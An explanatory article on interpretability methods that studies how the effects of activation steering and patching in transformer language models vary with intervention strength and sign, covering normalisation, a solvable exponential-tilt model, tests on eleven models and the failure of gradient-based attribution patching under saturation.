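# Varying the strength and sign of activation interventions to test whether their effects are smooth

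## What a sweep of intervention strength measures

A neural network computes its output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. To learn what some of these numbers do, researchers can change them while the network runs and observe the output. A single experiment often tests only one strength of change. In a sweep, researchers repeat the experiment over a range of strengths, usually including negative ones, which reverse the direction of the change. They then plot the effect against the strength, producing what pharmacologists call a dose-response curve. Researchers hope to learn from the curve's shape whether the network responds gradually to the changed activations, switches at a threshold, or simply works worse when its activations are disturbed in any way.

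### Patching and steering

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running sum at a position the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and position. The model uses the final vector to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

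Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one of the new activations with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. The technique is still a central tool for working out what a trained network computes, according to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), which also proves that patching one site at a time can miss interactions between sites. In its plain form, a patch replaces the activation completely, so its strength can't be varied.

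Steering has one. The researcher chooses a direction v, the steering vector, and during the run replaces the activation h:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and its sign sets whether the intervention pushes along v or against it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. It subtracted a model's activations on one prompt ("Hate") from those on another ("Love") and added a multiple of the difference to the activations in later runs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) averaged the difference over many pairs of multiple-choice prompts with opposite answers, which gives a less noisy vector. The formula has stayed the same since, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau,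 2026) derives the curves to expect from it in a solvable model.

### What a single strength leaves open

Suppose that adding v at α = 4 raises the share of replies showing some behaviour from 20% to 60%. The share may have risen gradually, by ten points for each unit of strength, or entirely between 3.9 and 4. The direction of v may also be irrelevant, if adding any vector of that size disrupts the model in a way that makes the behaviour more common. A single measurement can't distinguish these possibilities or show what happens at strengths beyond 4. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a comparison of steering methods in which the frequency of the target concept rose steadily with strength at later layers, but rose and then fell at earlier layers. When the frequency rises and then falls, a weak intervention and a strong one can produce the same score.

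Disruption is a serious rival explanation because damage to the model can look like a successful intervention. A common measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch which damages the model indiscriminately will push its output towards a uniform guess. If the model was confident of the wrong answer, the damage lowers that answer's score, and the logit difference improves even though the patch has not restored the right answer.

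In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue for dense sweeps over before-and-after comparisons. They built a vector from reassuring and unreassuring replies, added it at the first layer of GPT-2 Small, and measured the preference for the reassuring reply at later layers. The preference rose steeply with α one layer later, but the slope was shallow by the last layer. A single before-and-after comparison would have given one difference per layer, without showing whether it was typical of neighbouring strengths.

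### The units of strength

A strength of 4 means little without a unit. In raw units, α multiplies the vector as originally computed. Turner and colleagues used raw units and report that magnitudes below 15 are typical. Raw strengths are hard to compare between models because the size of the residual stream differs. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the average norm (length) of the residual stream at the steered layers is about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. An added vector of length 10 is therefore 29% of the Llama norm but only 0.6% of the Qwen norm.

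The usual remedy is to express the push as a fraction of the residual-stream norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push to the norm of the token it is applied to and sweeps the fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses the same kind of unit because norms grow with model size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) explains that giving every vector the same length within a layer is not enough, because the scale of the residual stream changes with depth and architecture. It therefore sweeps α and reports the relative size alongside. The relative size also depends on which tokens the norm is averaged over. In the Qwen model just mentioned, the norm was about 1,577 over the prompt but only 840 over the completion, so a push of length 1,000 was 63% of the prompt norm and 119% of the completion norm.

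Pushing by an equal fraction of the activation norm does not guarantee an equal effect, either. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) pushed Llama 3.3 70B by up to 12 units, about the median norm of 12.1 at that layer, and the replies stayed fluent. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a small Qwen model stayed coherent when pushed by one average norm but not by 1.5. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its coefficients by each layer's activation norm, which in a 2-billion-parameter model was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same grid of coefficients therefore produced pushes about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, where the text became incoherent.

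Intervention strength can also be measured against natural scale, the size of the activation differences that ordinary inputs produce at the same place, which can be far smaller than the activation norm. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a vision-language model, found residual norms of 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral inputs had norms of 33 to 59. The study rejected one full norm as a unit because it would have been roughly seven times any contrast in the data and would produce degenerate text. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies natural scale prompt by prompt, rescaling the vector to the distance between the activations on a correct prompt and on a shuffled copy of it. A raw difference of averages partly includes natural scale already, since α = 1 moves the activation by the average gap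 between the two sets of prompts. This unit matters most for arguing that a model normally uses a direction, because an intervention several times larger than any natural difference tests the model in a state it may never enter by itself.

### A curve that bends and a line that does not

The choice of readout can bend a curve as much as anything inside the network. Take a model that must answer yes or no, and let p be the probability of yes. The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which here is the same thing as the logit difference. Suppose that steering changes them in the simplest possible way:

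log-odds = α − 2, and so p = 1/(1 + e^(2 − α))

| α | Log-odds | Probability of yes | Answer under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 0.02 | no |
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| 6 | 4 | 0.98 | yes |

Each two-unit increase in α adds exactly two to the log-odds. The probability gains 38 points between α = 0 and α = 2 but only 10 between 4 and 6, and the next two units would add less than two points. This saturation comes from the probability's ceiling at 1, but a researcher who plotted only the probability might look for its cause in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching, where a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. When readouts disagree, they trust the logit difference most, partly because each transformer component adds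 to the residual stream and so contributes roughly additively to the logit difference.

Greedy decoding also makes a gradual change in probability look abrupt. The model always outputs the most probable token, so in the example it answers no at α = 1.99 and yes at α = 2.01, although the probability differs by only half a percentage point. In a longer reply, the first changed token affects everything after it, so two runs with almost identical probabilities can produce quite different texts. Sampling many answers at each strength according to their probabilities would recover the gradual curve.

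Real sweeps can come close to the idealised line. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) steered several models between short and long time horizons, raised the coefficient from zero to one in ten steps, and fitted each curve with a two-parameter logistic function, the curve produced when log-odds are linear in α. Over 468 fits, the median R² (the share of variation the fit accounts for) was 0.99999. The probability came from a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's final-layer activations as input, so the fits describe how those activations move but don't show what the model would write. Under one type of prompt, the probability of the long horizon for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was already near its ceiling without steering, at 0.93. Its curve therefore never rose through 0.5, and the strength at which p = 0.5, the usual summary figure, did not exist.

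### Splitting the effect by sign

If a direction carries a concept, pushing against it should undo what pushing along it does. A simple calculation separates the part of an effect that follows the sign from the part that ignores it. Write f(α) for the measured behaviour at strength α. The odd part is

[f(α) − f(−α)]/2

and the even part is

[f(α) + f(−α)]/2 − f(0).

The behaviour at +α equals the baseline plus the odd part plus the even part. At −α the odd part changes sign and the even part stays the same. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20% of unsteered replies, in 60% at +α and in 50% at −α. Someone who tested only +α would report a rise of 40 points. The odd part is 5 points and the even part is 35, so most of the change does not depend on the sign of the intervention, and the concept the vector is meant to represent explains little of it.

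| Case | At −α | At 0 | At +α | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Log-odds = α − 2, α = ±2 | 2 | 12 | 50 | 24 | 14 |
| Clarifying questions, Llama 3.3 70B, α = ±12 | 0 | 40 | 86 | 43 | 3 |
| Coordination with other AIs, Llama 2 13B, α = ±1 | 20 | 22 | 39 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 2 13B, α = ±1 | 56 | 63 | 60 | 2 | −5 |

(All figures are percentages or percentage points.)

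The second row shows how an even part measured in probability can mislead. Its log-odds change linearly with intervention strength, by equal amounts for the two signs, yet the probability rises by 38 points one way and falls by 10 the other because it started at 12% and had little room to fall. This floor alone produces an even part of 14 points, which disappears when the probabilities are converted to log-odds. The invented example remains almost as lopsided after the same conversion, with an odd part of 0.2 and an even part of 1.6, so a floor doesn't explain its asymmetry.

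The third row, from Jalal-Kamali, shows how often the model asked a clarifying question when a direct answer was possible. On 50 test prompts, strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12 gave rates of 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86%. The odd part is larger in size than the even part at every nonzero strength. At ±6 the even part is −8 points, or four prompts. The rate is already zero at −12, so a stronger negative intervention could not lower it further, even if it kept changing the model.

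The last two rows come from Panickssery and colleagues, who averaged the probability of the answer matching each behaviour over 50 questions. For coordination with other AIs, the positive push added 17 points and the negative one took away 2. A floor may explain the difference, since an average of 22% can include many questions already near zero. Converting the published average to log-odds would not show whether it does, because the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. Sycophancy fell under both signs, which neither a floor nor a ceiling can cause. If the differences are more than noise, some questions were anti-steerable inputs, on which the vector moves behaviour the wrong way.

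### Steep slopes and true jumps

Whether a response can jump depends on where in the system one measures it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the final hidden vector of a standard transformer is a real-analytic function of its parameters and input embeddings. This is a strong form of smoothness, in which the function equals a convergent power series around every point. The proof works because attention, normalisation, the linear maps and common activation functions such as GELU are each analytic, and so is any composition of analytic functions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the output probabilities.

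The theorem concerns changes to the input, but the argument also applies to steering, because the layers above the steered one form the same kind of chain and h + αv is a straight line in α. So in a dense transformer, one in which every token passes through all the parameters, the logits vary continuously with α. An activation function with a corner, such as ReLU, would make the curve continuous but not smooth. Computers use finite-precision numbers, however, so any computed curve changes in small steps at a fine enough scale.

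A genuine jump therefore needs a discrete step somewhere. Greedy decoding is one such step, and a judge's cut-off is another. If a second model scores each reply from 1 to 10 and the experimenter counts everything above 5 as showing the behaviour, a tiny change in wording can change whether a reply counts. A third is inside the network itself. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router scores a set of sub-networks for each token and only the k highest-scoring ones run. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a layer is smooth as long as the selected set stays the same, and jumps where an active and an inactive expert tie for the last of the k places.

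For a push applied directly to the router's input, the position of the jump follows from a line of algebra. Expert i has the score zᵢ + αwᵢ, where zᵢ is its score without steering and wᵢ measures how far the router's weights for that expert line up with v. Experts i and j tie at

α = (zᵢ − zⱼ)/(wⱼ − wᵢ)

and if the tie falls at the edge of the selected set, the layer's output changes there by the difference between the two experts' outputs, times the weight they share at the tie. (In practice a normalisation step comes first and shifts the exact position.) Tran Huu and colleagues also prove that an input drifting at random will almost surely cross such a boundary in finite time, and that the first crossing almost surely involves a single pair of experts. A long enough sweep in a model of this type could well cross several.

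A continuous curve can be arbitrarily steep, and a sweep tests only finitely many strengths, so a steep stretch can look like a jump. If the log-odds are 20(α − 2), for instance, a grid with neighbouring points at 1.5 and 2.5 shows the probability going from almost 0 to almost 1 in one step. With steps of 0.1, the largest rise between neighbouring points, from 1.95 to 2.05, is 46 percentage points. With steps of 0.01, it is 5. The largest gap between neighbours on a continuous curve shrinks towards zero as the grid gets finer, whereas the gap at a true jump stays about the same size however small the step. Refining the grid around the steep stretch is therefore the way to tell the two apart, and a coarse grid shows only that the curve is steep there. The "tipping points" that Ismail and colleagues report in GPT-2 Small, for example, are places where the preferred answer changes because a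 continuous logit difference crosses zero.

Averaging can instead produce an orderly curve even when every prompt has a threshold at which its label switches. In Jalal-Kamali's sweep, the model decoded greedily and a panel of models gave each reply one label, so each prompt could only switch from one label to another. The prompts switched at different strengths, and the overall rate climbed in an orderly way from 0 to 86%.

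### Controls

The run at α = 0 should use the same code as all the others. Jalal-Kamali's α = 0 run gave 40%, compared with 42% in the original evaluation on a commercial server, so the change of software had little effect on the behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) compares every steered reply with an unsteered reply to the same prompt from the same run.

Random directions of equal size test for disruption, but they can also have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), an experiment on the open model OLMo, a random push at strength 16 lowered the rate of the target category, SOCIAL, by 6.6 points. Relative to that random push, the real vector raised the rate by 23.7 points with a positive sign and lowered it by 17.8 with a negative one. Relative to no steering, the changes were about +17 and −24, so which sign appears stronger depends on the baseline.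 The odd part, half the difference between the two signed effects, is 21 points in both cases because the baseline cancels out. The study acknowledges that one random direction is a small sample. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random pushes made some larger Qwen models drift towards English, and recommends judging a vector against the model's background sensitivity rather than expecting random directions to have no effect.

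Each readout has its own quirks, so it helps to record several. Ismail and colleagues recorded the logit difference, the probability difference, the rank of the answer, and two measures of how far the model's predictions had moved overall. When the model writes freely, the experimenter also has to check that the text still makes sense and still has the format that the scoring program expects. *Representation Without Control* required its model to answer with two whole numbers and reports results separately for replies that contained exactly two, since malformed replies can yield misleading figures. Choosing the strength after seeing the results will make the vector look more effective than it is. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) avoids this by fixing the direction, layer, position and strength before scoring any test answer.

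## The curve theory predicts, checked on eleven language models

A measured curve is easier to interpret if we know what the simplest possible network would produce. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked this out for a model small enough to solve on paper, then ran sweeps on eleven real language models to see how much of the solution still holds. Nearly all of their results follow from one formula for how steering reweights the next token.

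### The solvable model

In the model, each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. The paper's example has nine tokens: three lower-case letters, three upper-case letters and three Greek letters. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens of only one concept, so "aab" is a lower-case context and "ABB" is an upper-case one. The next token can come from any concept, but a token z is more likely to follow a context of its own concept (probability a_z) than any other context (probability b_z).

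The theory replaces the network's usual layers with a separate vector h for each context, which training can set freely. A matrix W, the linear decoder, turns that vector into logits. This simplification, called the unconstrained features model, assumes that a large network is flexible enough to give every context whatever vector works best. The theory also assumes perfect training, where the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data. This second assumption is harmless for a simple dataset of this kind, because gradient descent reached a loss of about 1.3318 and the lowest possible loss was about 1.3317.

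The steering vector v is again a difference of averages, here the average h of some positive contexts minus that of some negative ones. Adding αv to a context's vector changes its logits by αWv. Because the decoder is linear, Wv equals the average logits of the positive contexts minus the average logits of the negative ones. After perfect training, each logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, and the softmax ignores shared constants. In effect, then, steering adds αM(z) to the logit of token z, where

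M(z) = (average of log p(z) over positive contexts) − (average of log p(z) over negative contexts).

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. It measures how much likelier the token is after positive contexts than after negative ones. Exponentiating gives the steered probability:

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where p(z) is the probability without steering and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Tokens of the target concept have M(z) = log(a_z/b_z), which is positive. All other tokens have an M of zero or less, and it is exactly zero for a token whose concept never appears among the negative contexts.

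The tilt needs much weaker assumptions than these. If a researcher adds any vector just before a linear decoder and a softmax, the same formula holds, with M(z) equal to the dot product of the vector and the token's row of W. Perfect training adds only the guarantee that this dot product matches the log-odds in the data. A random vector would therefore produce the same family of curves, so the link to a concept has to come from which tokens become more likely.

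### Most tokens rise and then fall

Differentiating the formula gives

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·[M(z) − average M]

where the average uses the steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high M, so the average itself climbs as α increases, from the lowest M in the vocabulary to the highest. (Its rate of increase is the variance of M, which can't be negative.) A token with an intermediate M rises until the average overtakes it and falls from then on. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest fall throughout. Since target tokens have positive M and the others don't, every off-target token peaks at a lower strength than every target token.

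Take three tokens that are equally likely without steering and have M = 2, 1 and 0.

| α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| −1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The middle token's probability falls by 22 points under both signs. The softmax alone produces this symmetry, because a different competing token gains probability under each sign. Nothing here is damaged, and the other two tokens' probabilities closely follow the sign. But if only the middle token were recorded, the effect would have an even part and no odd part, which looks like a disruption that doesn't depend on direction.

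Converting to log-odds removed the floor effect in the earlier yes-or-no example, but it does not remove this asymmetry between the tokens' curves. The log-odds of the middle token against everything else drop from −0.69 at α = 0 to −2.02 at both α = 2 and α = −2. The log-odds between two individual tokens remain linear in α. The middle token's log-odds against the first token fall by exactly α, and its log-odds against the third rise by exactly α. With more than two possible answers, a researcher who wants a straight line has to compare them in pairs.

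The steering strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. In the three-token case, the middle token peaks where the other two are equally likely, at α = ½·log(p₃/p₁), where p₁ and p₃ are their unsteered probabilities. If the third token starts at 0.90 and the other two at 0.05 each, the middle token peaks at α = 1.45, where its probability has doubled to 0.11. A strength that suits one prompt should therefore be too weak or too strong for another. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered three models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts and found that the effective range of strengths varied substantially across both concepts and prompts. Moving peaks would produce this variation, but the study's outcomes were labels on generated text, not token probabilities, and other mechanisms could also shift the range.

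### From tokens to concepts

Let F be the total probability of all the tokens in a concept. Adding up the token derivatives gives

dF/dα = F(1 − F)·gap

where the gap is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. The log-odds of the concept therefore change at a rate equal to the gap. With a constant gap this is exactly the logistic curve from the previous section. For the target concept the gap is always positive, so its probability climbs all the way from 0 to 1 without ever turning back.

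The gap need not be constant, though. Probability also moves between tokens within the concept, so a slowly rising curve can suddenly steepen if the target token is rare and has a very high M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues express the result as a hyperbolic tangent (an S-shaped function) of another function of α, and describe the curve as sigmoidal. One can write any probability strictly between 0 and 1 in that form, so the form alone predicts little. The theory's testable predictions are that the target's curve never falls and that its log-odds never change faster, per unit of strength, than the difference between the highest and lowest M.

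If the gap is constant, the strength at which the concept reaches a probability of one half is its negated starting log-odds divided by the gap. A prompt that already favours the concept lowers this threshold without making the vector more effective. A change in steepness means that the gap has changed. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, the logistic fits for the two types of prompt differed in both threshold and steepness, so a difference in starting log-odds alone cannot explain the results.

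The effect on the other concepts depends on their M values. If all of a concept's tokens rank below the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls steadily as α increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues contradict themselves about concepts with neither the highest nor the lowest M. They write that such a concept's probability returns to its unsteered value at large strengths, but in their formula the limiting change is minus the concept's average starting probability, which leaves it with a probability of zero. The proof supports the formula, and Garreau describes these curves as having "a bump shape" in his slides for a February 2026 talk on the work.

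The formula holds for the nine-letter vocabulary. Suppose that each token has a probability of 0.30 after its own concept and 1/60 after any other, that lower case is the target and that all the negative contexts are upper-case. Then M is 2.89 for the lower-case letters, −2.89 for the upper-case letters and 0 for the Greek ones. After a Greek context, the total probability of the Greek letters is 0.90 without steering, 0.50 at α = ±1, 0.05 at ±2 and 0.003 at ±3. After an upper-case context, it starts at 0.05, rises to 0.11 at α = 0.5 and then falls towards zero. Steering towards lower case can therefore make a third, unrelated concept more likely at small strengths and less likely at larger ones.

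### The cost in cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text, so it rises when a model predicts the text less well. In the solvable model the increase near α = 0 is approximately

½ · α² · (variance of M, averaged over contexts).

The predicted curve has no linear term because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, so a small step in either direction raises the loss by the same amount. A real model is not exactly at the minimum for any given text, so a small step in one direction could in principle improve its predictions slightly.

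The quadratic is accurate only near α = 0. For the three equally likely tokens above, it gives an increase of α²/3. At α = 0.5, the quadratic and the exact increase are both 0.08. At α = 2, the quadratic gives 1.33 while the exact increase is 1.04, and at α = 4 it gives 5.33 while the exact increase is 2.92. Far from zero, the exact increase in this model becomes linear.

A model steered towards joy predicts joyful words more often than ordinary text contains them, so its cross-entropy on ordinary text rises even if everything it writes is fluent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance, but the loss in their theory is just a result of this intended effect. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account, in which usefulness declines mainly when the intervention pushes activations out of the region that the model can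 turn into valid text. The solvable model has no such region. A rise in cross-entropy fits both explanations, so anyone checking whether a model still writes sensibly has to examine the text it generates.

### Very large strengths

The solvable model also lacks normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales each vector to a standard size. Normalisation changes what happens at the ends of the curve. In a real transformer, the vector before the final normalisation is

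h + αv + R(α)

where h is the activation at the steered layer and R(α) collects everything the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input before using it, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. Eventually αv dwarfs the other two terms, and the final normalisation returns nearly the same vector whatever the prompt was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits converge to those of the normalised steering vector alone. The output then no longer depends on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off instead of growing forever.

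They suggest using this limit to shorten the search for a good strength. A researcher would search only strengths below the point where the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt, then choose the one that gives the most concept presence while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set threshold.

The limit also makes sign reversal uninformative at extreme strengths. Under RMSNorm, a common normalisation that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, the limiting logits for negative strengths are exactly the negatives of those for positive strengths. The ranking of the vocabulary therefore reverses, as it would for a random vector.

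Normalisation starts to bend the curve long before the limit. If v is perpendicular to the activation and we ignore what the later layers add, a push s times as long as the activation gives a normalised vector with a fraction s/√(1 + s²) of its length along v. That fraction is 0.45 for a push of half the activation norm, 0.71 for one norm, 0.89 for two and 0.97 for four, so going from two norms to four adds only 0.08. The logit difference between two tokens, which is linear in steering strength in the solvable model, can therefore saturate in a transformer even if no later layer reacts to the steering.

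### Tests on eleven models

The models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained themselves, to Qwen 3 8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The experiments covered 12 concepts: apathy, depression, evil, humour, impoliteness, joy, lying, optimism, sycophancy, mathematics, coding and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B generated 500 positive texts. The negatives in the main experiments were 500 texts that the steered model generated from an empty prompt. Steering added the vector at every position of the prompt, usually in a middle layer.

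They looked for tokens whose probability rises and then falls by taking the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 and tracing their probabilities back to α = 0. Most rose to a peak and then declined, and a few kept rising. Selecting tokens at α = 200 favours those that gained from steering, but it does not force them to peak before that point, so the peaks are evidence for the prediction. Most of the tokens also suited the concept, such as "murderous" and "terror" for evil, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The pattern also appeared with contrastive negatives, with vectors built from only ten prompt pairs, and when they steered only the last token.

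The models matched the theory less closely on which tokens dominate at large strength. The theory predicts that the tokens with the highest M will dominate. This held at the final layer but generally not at intermediate ones, where later layers transform the vector before it reaches the decoder. Steering an early layer often favoured tokens unrelated to the concept. At α = −200, the top tokens were all unrelated to it too, which is unsurprising because the negatives were generic text rather than examples of an opposite concept.

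At each strength, the concept curves use 384 texts, made by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts. Gemma 3 12B judged whether each text expressed the concept, under lenient instructions that accepted a single related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. The curves were mostly sigmoidal in the main experiments, but in the appendix, which covers more layers and concepts, the prediction is described as "partially verified (more often true than false)". Curves for lying were less clean than those for joy, early layers gave erratic results, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.

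Some departures from the predicted sigmoid had an identifiable cause. At certain strengths, the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the model produced degenerate text with few concept words. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of sadness and gibberish that should not count as evil, removed most of the early spike. Taimeskhanov and colleagues wrote that prompt after seeing the dip, so the result explains the anomaly but does not independently test the sigmoid. Three instruction-tuned judges from different model families gave similar curves, while a small base model used as a judge gave unreliable ones.

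Cross-entropy gave the most regular results. On one million tokens of web text, it formed a U shape around α = 0 for every model and levelled off at large strengths of either sign. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as steering towards evil grew stronger.

### Two earlier accounts of the curve

Earlier work had assumed the S shape. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) wanted a single score that rises with a steering vector's effect and falls as fluency is lost. To compute it, they assumed that the change in concept probability follows tanh(α) and that log-perplexity, which is the same as cross-entropy, grows as α². They chose both forms by looking at measured curves, and fitted the quadratic only to points with a perplexity below 2,000.

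The theory only partly supports these assumptions. It predicts a quadratic only at small strengths, but von Rütte and colleagues applied one across a much wider range. Their method also rescaled every steered activation to its original length, so the activation approaches a fixed vector as α grows, and perplexity must eventually level off. Their fitted tanh is always steepest at α = 0, but in the theory, a curve with a constant gap is steepest where the concept's probability is one half. For a concept that starts out rare, that point is some way above α = 0. They also steered between 8 and 32 layers at once, whereas the theory covers a single push.

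*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proves a result that seems to conflict with the new ones. The proof concerns pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". If the added vector is the true direction from male to female, increasing its strength raises the probability of "queen", given that the next word is one of the two. For a pair that differs only in an unrelated respect, such as "king" and "King", the corresponding probability stays constant. In LLaMA-2 7B, as the strength increased from 0 to 0.4, the logarithm of the probability ratio of "queen" to "king" rose, while that of "King" to "king" barely changed. After "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

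Taimeskhanov and colleagues report a slight disagreement with Park and colleagues, because off-target concepts do change in their model. They suspect that the difference comes from the assumptions and from how each side defines concept probability. The definitions are enough to explain it. Suppose that "king", "King", "queen" and "Queen" are equally likely, with M = 0 for the first two and M = 2 for the others. At α = 2, "king" and "King" have each fallen from 0.25 to 0.009, but their ratio is still exactly one. Park and colleagues measure this ratio, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the total probability. The exponential tilt implies both results, since the log-odds between two tokens change by α times the difference in their M, which is zero for this pair. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar linear rule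 by treating steering as a change in the prior odds of a concept.

### Where the theory stops

The least realistic assumption is that concepts never share tokens. "Reine" is both a French word and a female one, and a text can be joyful and medical at once. But the proofs also hold under a weaker condition, that target tokens have positive M and all other tokens have an M of zero or less. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that this separation seems to hold in their experiments.

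The theory's omission of layers above the steered one is more serious, because most steering happens in the middle of a network. Later layers can amplify the push, cancel it or change its direction, and each of these changes M as α grows. The formula then describes only the last step of the computation. A measured curve that rises and falls is compatible with the formula even if its shape comes from the layers in between.

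The theorems also concern a single next token, whereas the judge in the experiments scored whole replies. A reply counts as joyful if it contains any joyful word, so a small rise in probability at each position can produce a large rise over the full reply. If each of 100 tokens independently had a 1% chance of being such a word, 63% of replies would contain one, and at 3% it would be 95%. The judged curve can therefore saturate while the probability of the concept at any one position is still close to zero. Scores could also depart from the theory if the judge required coherent text, because they could then fall again at high strength, as they do in a later experiment on fifty behaviours.

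## Attribution patching and the saturation that gradients miss

Every activation patch needs its own run of the model, and there can be billions of possible patches. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients. It assumes that the dose-response curve of every patch is a straight line.

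### One slope for a whole curve

A patch becomes a sweep if the researcher moves the activation only part of the way. Let a be the activation in the original run, a′ the one from the other run, and M(t) the measured behaviour when the activation is a + t(a′ − a). The patch is complete at t = 1, so its effect is M(1) − M(0). Attribution patching replaces this difference with

(a′ − a) · (gradient of the measure at a),

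which is the slope of the curve at t = 0 times the full distance. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component. The estimate is exact if M(t) is straight, but a single slope can't show whether it is.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable function for which the slope fails completely:

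f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

As x increases from 0, f rises from 0, reaches 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Suppose x is 2 in the original run and the patch sets it to 0. Then f falls by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. The opposite patch, from 0 to 2, starts where the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect is 2, twice the actual change.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole line between the two values. In the example the gradient is 1 along half the line and 0 along the other half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 times 2 recovers the change. With several variables, the score of variable i is

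(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

where x′ is the starting input, or baseline. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of points, so the method is a sweep over intermediate doses that records slopes instead of effects. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend between 20 and 300 points. In the example, five evenly spaced points ending at x = 2 give an estimate of 0.8, and 25 give 0.96.

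### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attention contains this kind of flat region. An attention head compares a query vector at one token with key vectors at that token and earlier ones, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its score, the same curve as the probability of yes in the first section. Suppose a patch lowers the score, measured relative to the other keys, from 6 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.12. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.0025 × 8 = 0.02, about 45 times too small.

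Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

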